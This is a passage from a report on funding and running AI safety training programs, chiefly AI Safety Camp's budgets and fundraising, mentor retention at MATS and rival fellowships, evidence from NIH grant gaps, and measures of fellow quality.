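Edition 10 cost $189,000, roughly midway between the two budgets. Of that, $110,000 went to three organizers, $76,000 to participant stipends, and $3,000 to software and reimbursements. But Ellen reported raising only $103,000 in the 12 months before his next appeal, so the camp must have had other money.

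The organizers gave project leads and applicants plenty of notice of edition 10, announcing it about nine months ahead and warning that the stipend fund was empty or nearly so. In early December 2024, with the camp due to start in mid-January, they were still looking for money to pay participants' stipends.

### A price list for edition 11

In early 2025, Ellen told donors what edition 11 would look like at four levels of funding.

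| Raised | Projects | What the money would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 10, without a full edition | A basic income of $18,000 for each of two organizers |
| $40,000 | 25 | $30,500 for each of two organizers |
| $70,000 | 35 | A third organizer |
| $300,000 | 40 | Stipends |

(The organizers expected to add about $21,000 left over from earlier editions.)

Almost all the money at the first three funding levels pays for organizers' time. Going from 25 projects to 35 costs $3,000 per extra project, which is very cheap for a team of several people. Nearly all of the increase from $70,000 to $300,000 goes to stipends of $1,500 for each of 40 leads and $1,000 for each of about 150 team members, plus a 9% administrative fee.

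The lowest level was meant to keep the organizers from taking other jobs. Ellen argued that restarting the camp after they had left would cost more than keeping it going. Linsefors thought that without someone committed to the camp for the long term, it would have about a 50% chance of ending each year. Ellen had been that person from the beginning and also did nearly all the fundraising.

The appeal had a February 1 deadline for its first $15,000, and at one point in January it had raised about $6,000. It eventually raised $45,115, enough for 25 projects, but the organizers accepted 29. According to AI Safety Camp, Robert Kralisch, who had joined as an organizer for edition 10, chose 19 of 31 research proposals, and Ellen took on 10 projects aimed at stopping or pausing AI development. *AI Safety Camp 11* gave November 23, 2025 as the deadline for joining a team in the program, which ran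 from January to April 2026.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendation had also improved the camp's finances by then, so edition 11 doesn't clearly show what $45,000 can buy. Before the edition began, donors had given $20,000 that counted toward the fund's matching pledge. The organizers planned to spend the matched money on stipends for people in low-income countries, teams' expenses and a $10,000 pay rise.

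Ellen's fundraiser, *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, had a goal of $90,000, a minimum of $20,000 and no donations with 41 days left before its March 6, 2026 deadline. With matching, $90,000 would become $180,000, the top of the range in the camp's new budget. The budget, which doesn't mention stipends, puts the first $126,000 toward organizers' salaries and project costs, including up to $1,000 per project for tools and compute. Anything above that would let the camp plan further ahead, and at $180,000 it would look for another organizer.

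The unclaimed part of the matching pledge later fell from $90,000 to $50,000, which suggests that donors gave about $40,000 more. If the camp keeps its usual calendar, edition 12 will start in January 2027.

### Project leads instead of mentors

AI Safety Camp lets almost anyone with a suitable idea propose a project, so it avoids having to recruit mentors before funding is confirmed. Applicants need an idea and some research experience, according to *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp*. The camp doesn't have to persuade well-known researchers to give up their time or rely on their names to attract funders.

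Since edition 8, project leads have applied to AI Safety Camp in September and worked with the organizers in October to turn their ideas into plans. The plans go online in November so that anyone can apply to join a team, and leads interview applicants and choose their teams in December. In the first five editions, the organizers admitted people first, and everyone then thought up projects together. In *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*, Linsefors called this "kind of a mess" because it sometimes put people on a team who only superficially wanted the same thing.

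Having leads choose their teams also saves the organizers a lot of work. Reading applications used to take more of their time than anything else, and they were often unsure who would suit a project that needed particular skills.

The main thing the camp gives up is expert supervision. Some leads mentor their teams, but the camp doesn't require it, and a lead is not always the most experienced person on the team. Linsefors thought this mattered less in AI safety than it would in physics, because senior researchers in a young field have less established knowledge to pass on. That argument was more convincing in the field's early years. A newcomer to interpretability, for example, now has many methods to learn. She also thought the camp had lost something when participants stopped inventing projects together, and that moving online had weakened contact between teams.

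Because each project has its own lead, plan and team, the camp can drop one without affecting the others. It advertised 29 projects for edition 9, and 26 went ahead. An organizer who is unsure of the budget can also wait until the proposals are in to decide how many projects to accept, which is harder for a program that has already promised fellows to its mentors.

Giving feedback on proposals takes just as much work when funding is short. Every lead who applies gets individual comments, and the organizers called this their biggest bottleneck. When they were volunteers, they had to settle for a quicker review, and rejected a third of the proposals for restricting AI development and a fifth of the rest. For edition 11, Kralisch turned down 12 of 31 research proposals, or 39%. The rate may be higher because paid organizers have more time to look for problems, or because the later proposals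 were weaker.

Project leads accepted 192 of 420 applicants (46%) for edition 10, a far higher share than MATS accepts. The edition cost just under $1,000 per team member, about a fortieth of what one more fellow costs MATS, though a MATS fellow gets much more for the money. At that cost, a few private donors could keep the camp going with money that would have paid for only one or two more fellows at MATS.

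Even so, *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* (2025) describes teams that published papers, created resources for other researchers and received grants for further work, as well as participants who moved into full-time AI safety jobs. Linsefors expected such outputs to matter less than what people learned and whom they met, because three months of part-time work is not long and teams spend some of it getting to know each other.

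### Who can take part without a stipend

Participants in AI Safety Camp can keep their jobs or stay at university, and they don't need to move or get a visa. This makes going without a stipend much easier than in a full-time fellowship. The camp's normal stipend for a team member, $1,000 for three months, could replace some paid hours but not a salary. Ellen also saw it as a way to get people to commit.

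Demand for stipends was still high. In edition 10, the organizers offered $1,000 each to 42 team members from low-income countries and turned down 81 other requests. In total, 123 of the 192 team members, almost two-thirds, said a stipend would help them. That share may overstate how many needed one, because the camp paid anyone eligible who asked, so people had little reason to refuse.

Where someone lives only roughly indicates whether they need the money. A former participant who runs an AI safety group in Hungary pointed out that $1,000 may matter more to a Cambridge student struggling to buy groceries than to a student in a poorer country whose parents help out. He had received about $900 from the camp and thought it should have kept the money to pay organizers. Ellen said a handful of the 42 had written to say money was tight, and she guessed that the stipends were fairly well targeted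 overall. Checking everyone's finances would be more accurate, but for payments this small it could easily cost more than it saves.

Some evidence suggests that the restriction didn't put people off. Applications rose by 65% to 405 for edition 10, after the organizers warned publicly that they might not be able to pay everyone. But interest in AI safety was growing everywhere, so the rise doesn't mean stipends have no effect. The mix of applicants may also have changed, with more people who had savings or a salary and fewer who didn't. One participant in edition 11 was leaving a US government career in national security and AI governance, a very different position from a student who works evenings to pay rent.

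There seems to be no published comparison of dropout among paid and unpaid participants. The camp's figures of 130 and 159 for edition 9 don't provide one, because they appear to count different groups of people. The organizers could make the comparison for edition 10, since they know who asked for a stipend and who received one. It would be rough because the paid and unpaid participants lived in different countries, but a large difference would still be useful to know.

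Even a small stipend can matter to individuals. Chris Leong, who led a project in a recent edition, wrote that the stipend lowered his stress about money and let him focus on the work. Tristan Williams, another former lead, had reasonable doubts about whether stipends made sense, but thought the organizers should obviously be paid.

### Why larger funders stayed away

Many people who knew AI Safety Camp well were puzzled that it had so little money. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who recommends charities to donors, ranked it first among programs that bring new people into AI safety. Alumni with good jobs in the field credited it with getting them started. Critics and supporters have attributed the lack of funding to the quality of the projects, the organizers' views, and the budget.

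#### Quality of the projects

AI Safety Camp said that an evaluator who had assessed it for both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund was not very interested in most of its projects. Habryka, who considered an online edition of the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, gave similar reasons in public. He was unexcited by almost all of the project leads and their teams. He thought the leads were markedly worse than in earlier years, so the camp's past success didn't reassure him. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were very few.

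Linsefors replied that this was one person's opinion. The camp accepts any project that meets a minimum standard, so she expected anyone reading the list to dislike most of it, but she expected people to disagree about which projects were good. She thought this openness produced the few projects Habryka liked as well as the many he didn't. She also noted that he stopped supporting the camp just as money became scarce across the field.

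The organizers had commissioned an outside evaluation, Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. Arb followed 101 participants from editions 4 to 6 and found that 21 had published AI research after the camp but not before. Excluding those with earlier research experience left eight people whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. From this, Arb estimated that 5–10% of participants become AI safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

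That is cheap, but the estimate is shaky. It depends on judgments about eight people, and Arb's most pessimistic figure was $60,000 per researcher. Arb also has close ties to the camp. Its founders met there, and it uses one of them as its example of a typical researcher the camp produced. Most importantly, results from editions 4 to 6 can't show whether Habryka was right to complain that the camp got worse after 2021, when it began to rely more on project leads.

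Low funding may itself have lowered the quality of the projects. Linsefors said that with enough staff, the organizers could have done more to help leads improve their projects. If so, a funder who rejected the camp because of weak projects made it harder for the next edition to have better ones.

#### The organizers' views

Ellen believes nobody can make artificial general intelligence safe, and has campaigned publicly to stop its development. He coordinates the camp's projects with that aim. One potential donor wrote that they might have covered the entire funding gap if not for Ellen's recent public conduct and arguments. The donor had also heard people express hesitation about joining the camp because of him. Austin Chen of Manifund gave $1,000 but was reluctant to give much more, partly because he disliked the campaign to stop or pause AI.

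Ellen answered that the camp had hosted about five such projects and roughly five times as many other projects. Linsefors also supported the campaign, but thought technical research was worth doing too. Each organizer could accept projects independently, and she said Ellen had never accepted one that she would have rejected. She would have been surprised if many people stayed away because of him. The 65% rise in applications supports her view, though it can't show whether particular experienced people stayed away.

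The head of the responsible team at Open Philanthropy, who had evaluated the camp, said the organizers' involvement in protests played no part in the decision not to fund it. Some people had assumed that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund the camp because of its leaders' activism. Ellen said the camp didn't fit Open Philanthropy's grant programs and so had not applied to them, apart from its request to replace the FTX money. He also admitted that his public criticism of Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies had probably not helped.

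The former participant from Hungary suggested raising money separately for technical research and for advocacy, so that donors who disliked one could fund the other. Ellen resisted because he feared the organizers would split into factions and be paid unequally. By late 2025, however, donors could earmark gifts of $5,000 or more for an area of work. Of the first $20,000 they gave toward the match, $15,000 was for projects to stop or pause AI, so the views that put off some donors evidently attracted others.

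#### The budget

The same critic thought the stipends made the camp look needlessly expensive, since SPAR had shown that people will join a part-time program without them. Another reader suspected that the $300,000 goal discouraged small donors, who could easily miss that $15,000 was enough to keep something going. A $100 gift is 0.03% of $300,000 but 0.7% of $15,000. For edition 12, the organizers set a much lower goal and dropped stipends from the budget, though they haven't said they were following this advice.

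Funders had different reasons for withholding support. Habryka's objection was about quality, while some individual donors objected to Ellen. In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the camp $30,000 in speculation grants but no main grant. Its feedback was that it had around 100 projects to consider and less money to give. A year later, it recommended $200,000 for the camp, with Ellen still in charge.

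Lucius Bushnaq, an alumnus who gave $5,500, had come to ignore established funders' opinions of the camp because he thought they had been wrong about it since the first edition. Chen, however, saw a risk that organizers would leave because there was no money, and that funders would stay away because there was nobody to run the camp. He wondered whether this was why Linsefors was leaving. She said it wasn't, and that she was tired of organizing the same event.

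### When every edition might be the last

The organizers warned that they would not run edition 10 without funding, and later that edition 11 could not happen without private donors. Both editions went ahead. One commenter told them that they could not keep announcing that a camp might be the last, and that donors wanted them to restructure the program so it no longer needed rescuing.

Linsefors answered that the suggested changes were speculative, and that she would want more evidence that they would bring in money before restructuring anything. The camp had survived every year since 2017 by running what the organizers thought was the best program. Funding was unusually bad at the time, and she thought it might improve if they held on a little longer. The 2025 grant recommendation suggests she was right about the funding.

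The warnings weren't necessarily exaggerated either. Donors met the minimum each time, so nobody found out what would have happened otherwise. Edition 10's appeal came so close to failing that the organizers had to ask Manifund for two more weeks. But Ellen and Linsefors had already worked without pay on edition 9 when they had to, and a donor who knew this could reasonably guess that they would do it again.

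An organizer gains more by stating what each amount will buy, as the camp did for edition 11. Donors can then see that another $3,000 adds a project, without having to believe that the program is about to end. The organizer also has to keep to the stated amounts. If a program raises money for 25 projects and runs 35, donors will ask at the next fundraiser what the extra money was for, and the organizer needs to be able to show that another source paid for the other ten.

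### What to cut first

The camp's cuts fell on different people in each edition.

| Edition | Projects | Organizers | Stipends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (2024) | 26 | Two volunteers, with money for back pay found later | $99,000 available |
| 10 (2025) | 32 | Three, paid $110,000 in total | $76,000, for leads and people in low-income countries |
| 11 (2026) | 29 accepted | Two | Planned for people in low-income countries |
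| 12 (planned) | – | Paid from the first $126,000 | None in the budget |

In edition 9, the organizers lost their pay before participants lost their stipends, but only because a donor had restricted the remaining money to stipends. When the organizers could choose how to spend the money, they paid themselves first. For edition 11, any stipend money would go first to project leads, then to team members in low-income countries, then to everyone else.

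Paying organizers first makes sense for a program like this one, even though it can look self-interested. A team can work without stipends, but a proposal that nobody has time to review may waste three months of several people's time. Losing an organizer also affects later editions. The order in which the camp pays stipends makes sense for similar reasons, since a team probably can't continue its project without its lead.

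Full-time fellowships have less freedom to cut spending. MATS could lower its stipends, but neither it nor the Cape Town fellowship could have asked people to move to another city for three months unpaid, so the main option left was to take fewer fellows.

Meeting in person is the other large expense a program can drop. AI Safety Camp moved online because of the pandemic and stayed online, which saved it the cost of venues and flights. In late 2023 the organizers were still considering returning to in-person camps if they could raise enough money. Going online saves far more per person than reducing the stipend does, but a program can't easily switch once fellows have quit their jobs and booked flights.

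When organizers announce a cut can matter as much as what they cut. The camp said publicly, nine months before edition 10, that stipends were in doubt and whom it would pay first, so people who couldn't afford to take part unpaid had time to look elsewhere. The same announcement in December would have reached people already interviewing for a team, some of whom would have turned down other programs by then.

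## Keeping mentors from one cohort to the next

AI Safety Camp asks for new projects every year, so it doesn't depend on any particular project lead coming back. A fellowship built around mentors loses more when one leaves, because returning mentors already know how the program works and the organizers know from earlier fellows how well they supervise. The organizers also have to find a replacement, often before they know their budget.

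### Counting who comes back

MATS lists 23 mentors for Winter 2023–24, seven of whom (30%) had mentored in an earlier cohort. A growing program needs new mentors even if everyone stays, so this doesn't mean that 70% of its mentors left. A hypothetical program that keeps all 20 of its mentors and recruits another 40 has a retention rate of 100%, but only a third of the new cohort's mentors have mentored before.

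The retention rate is the share of the previous cohort's mentors who returned. Of the 15 mentors Rocket and colleagues named for Summer 2023, six are also on the winter list, a rate of 40%. The seventh returning mentor, Vanessa Kosoy, isn't counted because her earlier mentoring was not in that summer's cohort.

Four people from a New York University research group recruited fellows as a team, and the retrospective's summary may count them as one mentor in its total of 20. Using that total would raise the share of returning mentors to 35%, but the retention rate would stay at 40% because it is based on the 15 summer mentors.

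The winter list may also be incomplete, which matters more. When applications opened in October 2023, MATS named Owain Evans and Ethan Perez as winter mentors. Both had mentored that summer, but neither is on the final list. The retention rate was 40% if they withdrew, or 53% if they did mentor and MATS left them off the list.

In the spring of 2024, the MATS website listed 24 mentors for Summer 2024, including 11 (48%) of the previous winter's 23. The true share is probably higher, because applicants that summer could choose from 40 mentors, not only the 24 listed. For each pair of cohorts, the table also separates mentors who were new in the first cohort from those who had mentored before.

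| Cohort | On the next cohort's list | Experienced mentors | First-time mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 6 of 15 (40%) | 5 of 10 | 1 of 5 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 11 of 23 (at least 48%) | 4 of 7 | 7 of 16 |

First-time mentors came back less often both times. This fits MATS's view that new mentors expect too much progress on their own projects, but the difference would disappear if two or three people had chosen differently.

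A mentor who misses one cohort may still return. Evans and Perez are on the Summer 2024 list, so even if they did skip the winter, MATS had not lost them. Of the 15 mentors from Summer 2023, eight appear on at least one of the next two lists. Comparing consecutive cohorts is more misleading now that MATS runs three a year, because someone who mentors every summer misses two in a row and would count as lost each time. Organizers would learn more by counting how many mentors return within a year.

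MATS had 57 mentors in Summer 2025 and announced 100 for Summer 2026, but these totals don't show who came back. Some mentors clearly did, including Nanda, who is on every list above. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, he had worked with about 60 fellows and wanted more. It has also become harder to say who counts as a mentor, because in the megastream, someone eager to return may never appear as a mentor if their project attracts no fellows.

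Whether a mentor returns also depends on the program. MATS turned down more than half of the people who applied to mentor in Winter 2024–25, and some of them may have mentored before. An organizer should therefore record how many of the previous cohort's mentors wanted to return, how many the program accepted, and how many were matched with a fellow. If many want to return but few are accepted, the program is short of places or has become more selective. If few want to return, the organizer needs to find out why.

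### What mentors say about returning

After Winter 2023–24, mentors rated how likely they were to recommend MATS to other researchers, and the average was 8.2 out of 10. The net promoter score, which is the percentage answering 9 or 10 minus the percentage answering 6 or lower, was +37. Judging by MATS's percentages, about 19 mentors answered. One of them gave a 2, which MATS suspected had more to do with that mentor's circumstances than with the program. Without that answer, the average would be about 8.5.

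These scores are good, but a mentor can recommend a program and have no time to mentor again. PIBBSS asked its mentors a more useful question, whether they would want to return. Its 2024 fellowship brought researchers from fields such as neuroscience and mathematics to London for three months to work with AI safety mentors. PIBBSS reported that eight of nine mentors said afterward they were "pretty likely" or "somewhat likely" to want to mentor again. Six of eight rated the outcomes at 7 out of 10 or higher, and most considered the mentoring more useful than their typical work.

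Even these answers probably overstate how many mentors will return. "Somewhat likely" could mean little more than an even chance. If each of the eight mentors had a 70% chance of returning, PIBBSS should expect five or six of them. Mentors also answer such surveys before they know the dates, how many fellows they would get, or what else they might be doing then. Saying yes is polite and doesn't commit them to anything. Mentors who had a bad experience may not answer at all.

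Mentors who said yes to PIBBSS also had to wait to learn whether there would be another fellowship. PIBBSS said it would officially open the 2025 round once it had confirmed funding. In the meantime, it collected expressions of interest from possible fellows, partly to approach suitable mentors and funders in time. A mentor who was willing to return could have accepted other work before PIBBSS had anything definite to offer.

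### Why mentors might leave

No mentor seems to have said publicly that they left a fellowship because its renewal was uncertain. There are good reasons to think some have left for this reason, but mentors also leave for reasons unrelated to the fellowship's grants.

Getting too few fellows is the cause most directly connected to funding. Most MATS mentors in Winter 2023–24 got fewer than they had asked for, yet at least 11 of the 23 came back. This suggests a smaller allocation doesn't drive everyone away, though it may have discouraged some of the others. MATS could check by comparing return rates between mentors who got their maximum and those who didn't. The comparison would be imperfect because MATS gave more places to mentors it rated highly, who may have been keener to return anyway.

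Uncertain dates are probably harder on mentors with full calendars than on those with flexible ones. A researcher who can't find out in September whether a January cohort will run may agree to teach a course or lead a project instead. The organizers may never learn that funding was the reason, since the mentor will truthfully say they are busy.

Changing jobs can have the same effect but doesn't always. Shi Feng first mentored for MATS as part of the New York University group, and was at George Washington University by the time he appeared on the Summer 2024 list. Job changes are more likely to be tied to philanthropic funding for mentors at nonprofits than for those at companies.

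Some mentors have a poor experience that more money might not have prevented. Rocket and colleagues reported that one mentor took no fellows in Summer 2023 because no applicant met their standards. The following winter, another complained about meeting fellows on a couch in a public area because there were no meeting rooms. MATS said it would have found private space if it had known during the program. Asking mentors about such problems in the second week takes little effort, and an organizer who waits for the final survey can only fix them for the next cohort.

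### Rival fellowships

A mentor can also leave one fellowship for another. Constellation's Astra Fellowship is the clearest rival to MATS because it operates in the same city and draws on many of the same employers. Constellation planned the first Astra cohort for about 20 fellows, from January 8 to April 1, 2024. MATS's in-person winter program began the same day. Some MATS mentors said they would otherwise have mentored for a different program, and MATS thought they might have meant one of Constellation's.

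Astra then had a gap of 21 months, so its mentors could not return in 2025, however satisfied they were. The relaunch was due to begin on January 2, 2026, according to Opportunities for Youth (2025), a website that lists fellowships. It's unclear whether money caused the gap. MATS ran three cohorts in the meantime, so Astra mentors who wanted to continue had somewhere else to go.

The relaunch again put the two programs in direct competition, as MATS's winter cohort started three days after Astra's. Constellation offered fellows three to six months, so a mentor with a six-month fellow would have been busy until early July, a month into MATS's summer program. *Astra Fellowship*, a listing for the relaunch, advertised mentors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all of which also have staff who mentor for MATS. Constellation now says the fellowship lasts five months. In its own *Astra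 Fellowship*, it also promises dedicated research management, so mentors who value that help no longer have to choose MATS to get it.

Anthropic and OpenAI also run fellowships, which compete for their own researchers' time. A company that funds its own fellows can presumably tell a mentor well in advance how many there will be, but a charity waiting for a grant can't, even if the mentor would prefer to work with it.

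Still, mentors can work with more than one program. Gary Abel, a biosecurity researcher, has mentored for SPAR, MATS, ERA and a program run by Coefficient Giving, according to his profile on MATS's website. Moving between programs may even be good for the field, since fellows in each program benefit. But an organizer who has promised a funder particular mentors has to replace anyone who chooses a rival program that winter.

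### What happens when research grants arrive late

The closest causal evidence comes from American biomedical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds many university labs through R01 grants, which usually last four or five years before the head of the lab has to apply for renewal. Even when the NIH approves the renewal, the money can arrive after the old grant has run out. About a fifth of renewed grants have a gap of more than 30 days.

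Wei Yang Tham, an economist, has studied these gaps in two papers. Both include only grants that the NIH did renew, so they measure the harm from waiting for the money rather than from losing it. They use a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time in interrupted labs with changes in promptly renewed labs over the same part of the grant cycle. This removes the effect of any constant differences between the two groups.

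*Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) used university payment records for 356 renewals in labs with one R01 and 693 in labs with several. From three months before the grant expired to a year afterwards, interrupted labs with a single grant spent 52% less than uninterrupted ones, and 96% less in the worst month. One month after expiry they were paying about 87% fewer people from their NIH grants, though some of those people may have had other sources of pay. In interrupted labs with several grants, spending stayed fairly stable and the number of people paid fell by about 22%.

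Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, tracked people who worked in research labs by linking university records to tax and census data. Their sample had about 4,200 people in labs with a single R01 grant and 13,500 in labs with several. In the single-grant labs, a funding interruption raised the probability of having no job in the US by three percentage points, an increase of about 40%, and the effect lasted at least five years. About half of those affected appear to have left the country. People who kept working in the US earned 20% less than their peers in labs without a gap.

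The harm was very uneven. The probability of having no US job rose by 6.1 points for graduate students and postdocs, but the researchers found no effect on employment for faculty or for people in labs with several grants. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. The head of one lab recalled in an interview that a technician had taken a new job before the money came.

The NIH doesn't delay grants at random, and it may pay the labs it considers strongest first. But the main results held when Tham and colleagues accounted for how many times each lab had resubmitted its application. Labs with several grants showed no effect, which also makes it less likely that some hidden difference explains the results. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that a late grant drives away junior staff who depend on it.

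This evidence is much less informative about mentors. Most mentors resemble the faculty because their main salary doesn't depend on the fellowship's grant. But the studies measured employment, and a mentor can stop mentoring without changing jobs. The lack of an effect on faculty employment doesn't show that faculty would keep up an optional commitment of a few hours a week while its future was in doubt.

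The findings apply better to the people who work with mentors than to mentors themselves. Research managers and fellows on extensions are paid from grants, so a late grant could push them to look for other work, as it did the technician. A mentor might then leave because their best fellow has gone, or return to find that the research manager they liked has left. Mentors at small nonprofits are also more exposed if their own organization's grant is late.

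Tham's results also suggest how a fellowship could protect itself. The grants that protected the better-funded labs all came from the NIH, so the protection presumably came from having money that didn't run out all at once rather than from having several funders. MATS depends on Coefficient Giving for nearly all its donations, but it could get some of the same protection from two overlapping grants that end at different times. This would help if a funding decision came late, but it wouldn't help for long if Coefficient Giving lost interest in fellowships.

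### Making it easier to return

#### Research managers

MATS tested research managers with Perez in the autumn of 2023. Each week, a staff member asked his fellows about their progress, main obstacles, computing needs and any feedback for him, then sent him a report. Perez said the reports provided almost all the value he got from his individual check-ins. MATS offered the service to most streams that winter.

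Mentors liked research management, though less than they liked MATS as a whole. On average they rated their likelihood of recommending it at 7.7 out of 10, with a net promoter score of +7. When MATS asked mentors whether they wanted to keep working with their research manager, all but one said yes, and that one wanted a different manager. More than half said they probably wouldn't have found the time to give their fellows the same help themselves. The most common complaint, shared by 40% of mentors, was that their manager could use more research experience, which may be hard to fix.

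Retention rose from 40% to at least 48% after MATS introduced research managers between the two counts. The managers may not explain the rise, because it amounts to about two people and MATS's finances also improved. They still seem likely to help, because they reduce mentors' work and notice problems before a mentor gives up. Mentors valued the service at $88,000 in total for that cohort, and fellows valued it at about $96,000. An organizer can compare the combined $184,000 with the managers' salaries, though people tend to be imprecise when they price something they got for free.

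A runway grant can pay for research managers, because they are a staff cost, but not for extra places. A program waiting for a cohort grant can therefore keep its managers in touch with past mentors. If it lets the managers go to save money, it loses much of what it knows about how each mentor likes to work.

#### Commitments for more than one cohort

An organizer could invite a mentor for two cohorts at once and promise at least one fellow in each. Promising this to all 100 mentors for Summer 2026 would have meant funding most of the cohort, but promising it to the 20 the program most wanted to keep would have cost about $816,000 per cohort, which a funder might reasonably commit early. A two-cohort invitation would also let mentors plan projects longer than ten weeks, which should appeal to those who were disappointed with their own progress.

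The promise should go only to mentors who have done well. A program that keeps every mentor has no room for new ones, and MATS had about twice as many mentor applicants as positions in Summer 2025. Keeping everyone would also make it harder to change the mix of research the way MATS did when it reduced the share of interpretability. A retention rate close to 100% could mean that the organizers had stopped selecting which mentors to keep.

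Mentors who can't take part in every cohort may more realistically commit to returning the following summer than the following winter. MATS already takes mentor applications for two cohorts at once, so it could ask applicants which they prefer and give some of them a firm answer for both.

#### Early notice

Organizers can often announce dates long before they know the cohort size. In spring 2024, MATS's website gave dates for the coming summer program and for the winter program after it, which was more than seven months away, so mentors could at least keep those weeks free. PIBBSS more cautiously waited for funding before it opened its 2025 round, which avoided raising false hopes but gave mentors less to plan around.

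Telling mentors that funding is uncertain can also make them leave sooner. One lab head told Tham and colleagues that a union contract required the university to give staff six months' warning if their funding wasn't secure, and the researchers noted that people may change their plans after such a warning even if the money arrives on time. An organizer who tells mentors in July that a January cohort is in doubt will probably lose some who would otherwise have stayed.

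It's still better to tell mentors that funding is undecided. Mentors who learn in December that they have no fellows can no longer plan something else, and they are less likely to say yes next time. The organizer can limit the losses by telling each mentor when the funder will decide and the smallest number of fellows they would get if the funding is approved. The organizer can also promise them a place in the following cohort if the funding is refused, provided there is money for that cohort.

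## Judging whether the quality of applicants and fellows has changed

A program that keeps most of its mentors through a year of reduced funding still needs to know whether its fellows are as good as before. People who argue about this often mean different things by quality. They may be judging the whole applicant pool, the admitted fellows, or the weakest admitted fellow, and a funding cut affects each differently.

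### How a funding cut can raise the average

Suppose a program with six places admits candidates it rates 9, 9, 8, 8, 7 and 7 out of 10. Their average is 8. If a cut leaves only four places, the average rises to 8.5 and the weakest fellow is an 8 instead of a 7. The program looks better on both measures, but the applicant pool hasn't changed, and the program has rejected two people it would otherwise have admitted.

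The average rises this way only if the program drops the people it ranked lowest. MATS divides places among mentors, so a cut may instead remove a new mentor's only fellow, who could be stronger than someone a popular mentor keeps. A cut can also change the applicant pool, though more slowly. Losing applicants with good alternatives would weaken the pool, while losing those who were never very interested would make it smaller but stronger on average.

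Organizers rarely publish how many good applicants they turned away. Jacob wrote in *Lateral Workshop applications* that a three-day program for experienced professionals expanded after receiving over 700 applications and still had no room for some top candidates, but did not say how many.

A program can track applicant quality by counting everyone its mentors would accept, not just the people who get offers. For Summer 2026, MATS streams ranked 189 people, and 126 received offers. MATS treats rankings as the better measure because cohort size limits only the offers. If MATS had had money for only 100 places, 26 more people would have gone on the waitlist, but the count of 189 could have stayed the same. This works only if streams with one or two places still rank everyone they would be happy to take, so organizers should ask them to.

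### Mentors' ratings since 2024

MATS's comparisons between cohorts come from the same unsigned analysis as its 2026 selection figures, and again the tables are more reliable than the commentary. *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* covers four MATS cohorts, numbered 6.0 to 9.0. Each fellow's score is the average of mentors' ratings for skill in the research area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the mission.

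| Cohort | Fellows rated | Average out of 10 | Share scoring 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 (6.0) | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 (7.0) | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 (8.0) | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 (9.0) | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

The commentary describes the ratings as remarkably stable and puts the share scoring 8 or more at around 25–35%, although the table shows 22–40%. Winter 2026 did best on both measures. Its lead over Summer 2025 is larger than chance would usually produce between two cohorts of this size, but these are the highest and lowest of four cohorts, so some gap is to be expected. Winter 2026 was also the first cohort with partial central review, which may have helped. MATS cautions that it used different forms to measure quality in different cohorts, so part of the rise may come from the change in forms.

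None of this shows how a funding cut affects quality, because the comparison begins just after the cohorts that MATS described as short of money, Summer 2023 and Winter 2023–24.

The ratings can also drift because the mentors change. Suppose generous mentors give an average of 8 and strict ones an average of 7. If the share of fellows with generous mentors grows from 30% to 60%, the cohort's average rises from 7.3 to 7.6 even if the fellows are no better. That 0.3-point rise is most of the difference between the lowest and highest cohorts in the table. An organizer can partly correct for this by comparing only the ratings of mentors who took part in both cohorts.

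Mentors may also want different things from fellows than they used to. In the discussion of Kidd's essay *AI safety undervalues founders*, a commenter writing for MATS said that the bar had risen with every program for four years and that measures such as mentor ratings had consistently increased. Habryka thought the median fellow had obviously got worse, because many could not explain by the end of the program why AI might be an existential risk. He suspected that ratings were rising because more mentors wanted machine learning skills and MATS had found people who had them. The commenter basically agreed, but saw this as a good thing.

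The ratings available at the time don't show a consistent increase, at least from Summer 2024 onward, when they rose from 7.20 to 7.34 and then fell to 7.16. A fellow from both the Summer 2023 and Summer 2025 cohorts guessed that quality had slipped slightly, with fewer very impressive people, but also remembered more "very incompetent people" in the earlier cohort. If that is right, MATS may have raised the standard of its weakest fellows while admitting a smaller share of exceptional ones, and an average rating can't show both changes.

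Mentors rate fellows' knowledge of AI safety separately, but these ratings may not settle Habryka's complaint. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounts for 60–69% of the variation across the four ratings. MATS interprets this as a halo effect, in which a mentor who likes a fellow's experiments also gives them higher marks for everything else. Another possible explanation is that fellows who are good at one thing tend to be good at the others. Either way, a cohort of better programmers might get higher marks for safety knowledge without knowing more about safety.

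Mentors' ratings don't agree well with the grades that reviewers give to the research plans fellows write during the program. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports a correlation of 0.23 in Winter 2024–25, then 0.11 and 0.06 in the next two cohorts, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The grades also had almost no relationship with whether fellows later published. This matters because MATS used the grades in 2024 to help decide who received an extension.

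Publishing takes time, so publication rates make recent cohorts look worse. Just 14% of Winter 2026 fellows had a publication by the May 2026 analysis, a few months after they arrived. Among Summer 2024 fellows, 62% of those who left after the main program had published, compared with 94% of those who continued. MATS chose whom to extend, so the extra months don't explain the whole difference. Still, a program that cuts extensions to save money will probably see fewer papers even if its fellows are just as good.

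### A larger applicant pool

Completed applications rose from 878 for Winter 2024–25 to 2,210 for Summer 2026, but the Winter 2024–25 figure was unusually low. The increase from Summer 2024 to Summer 2026 was 87%.

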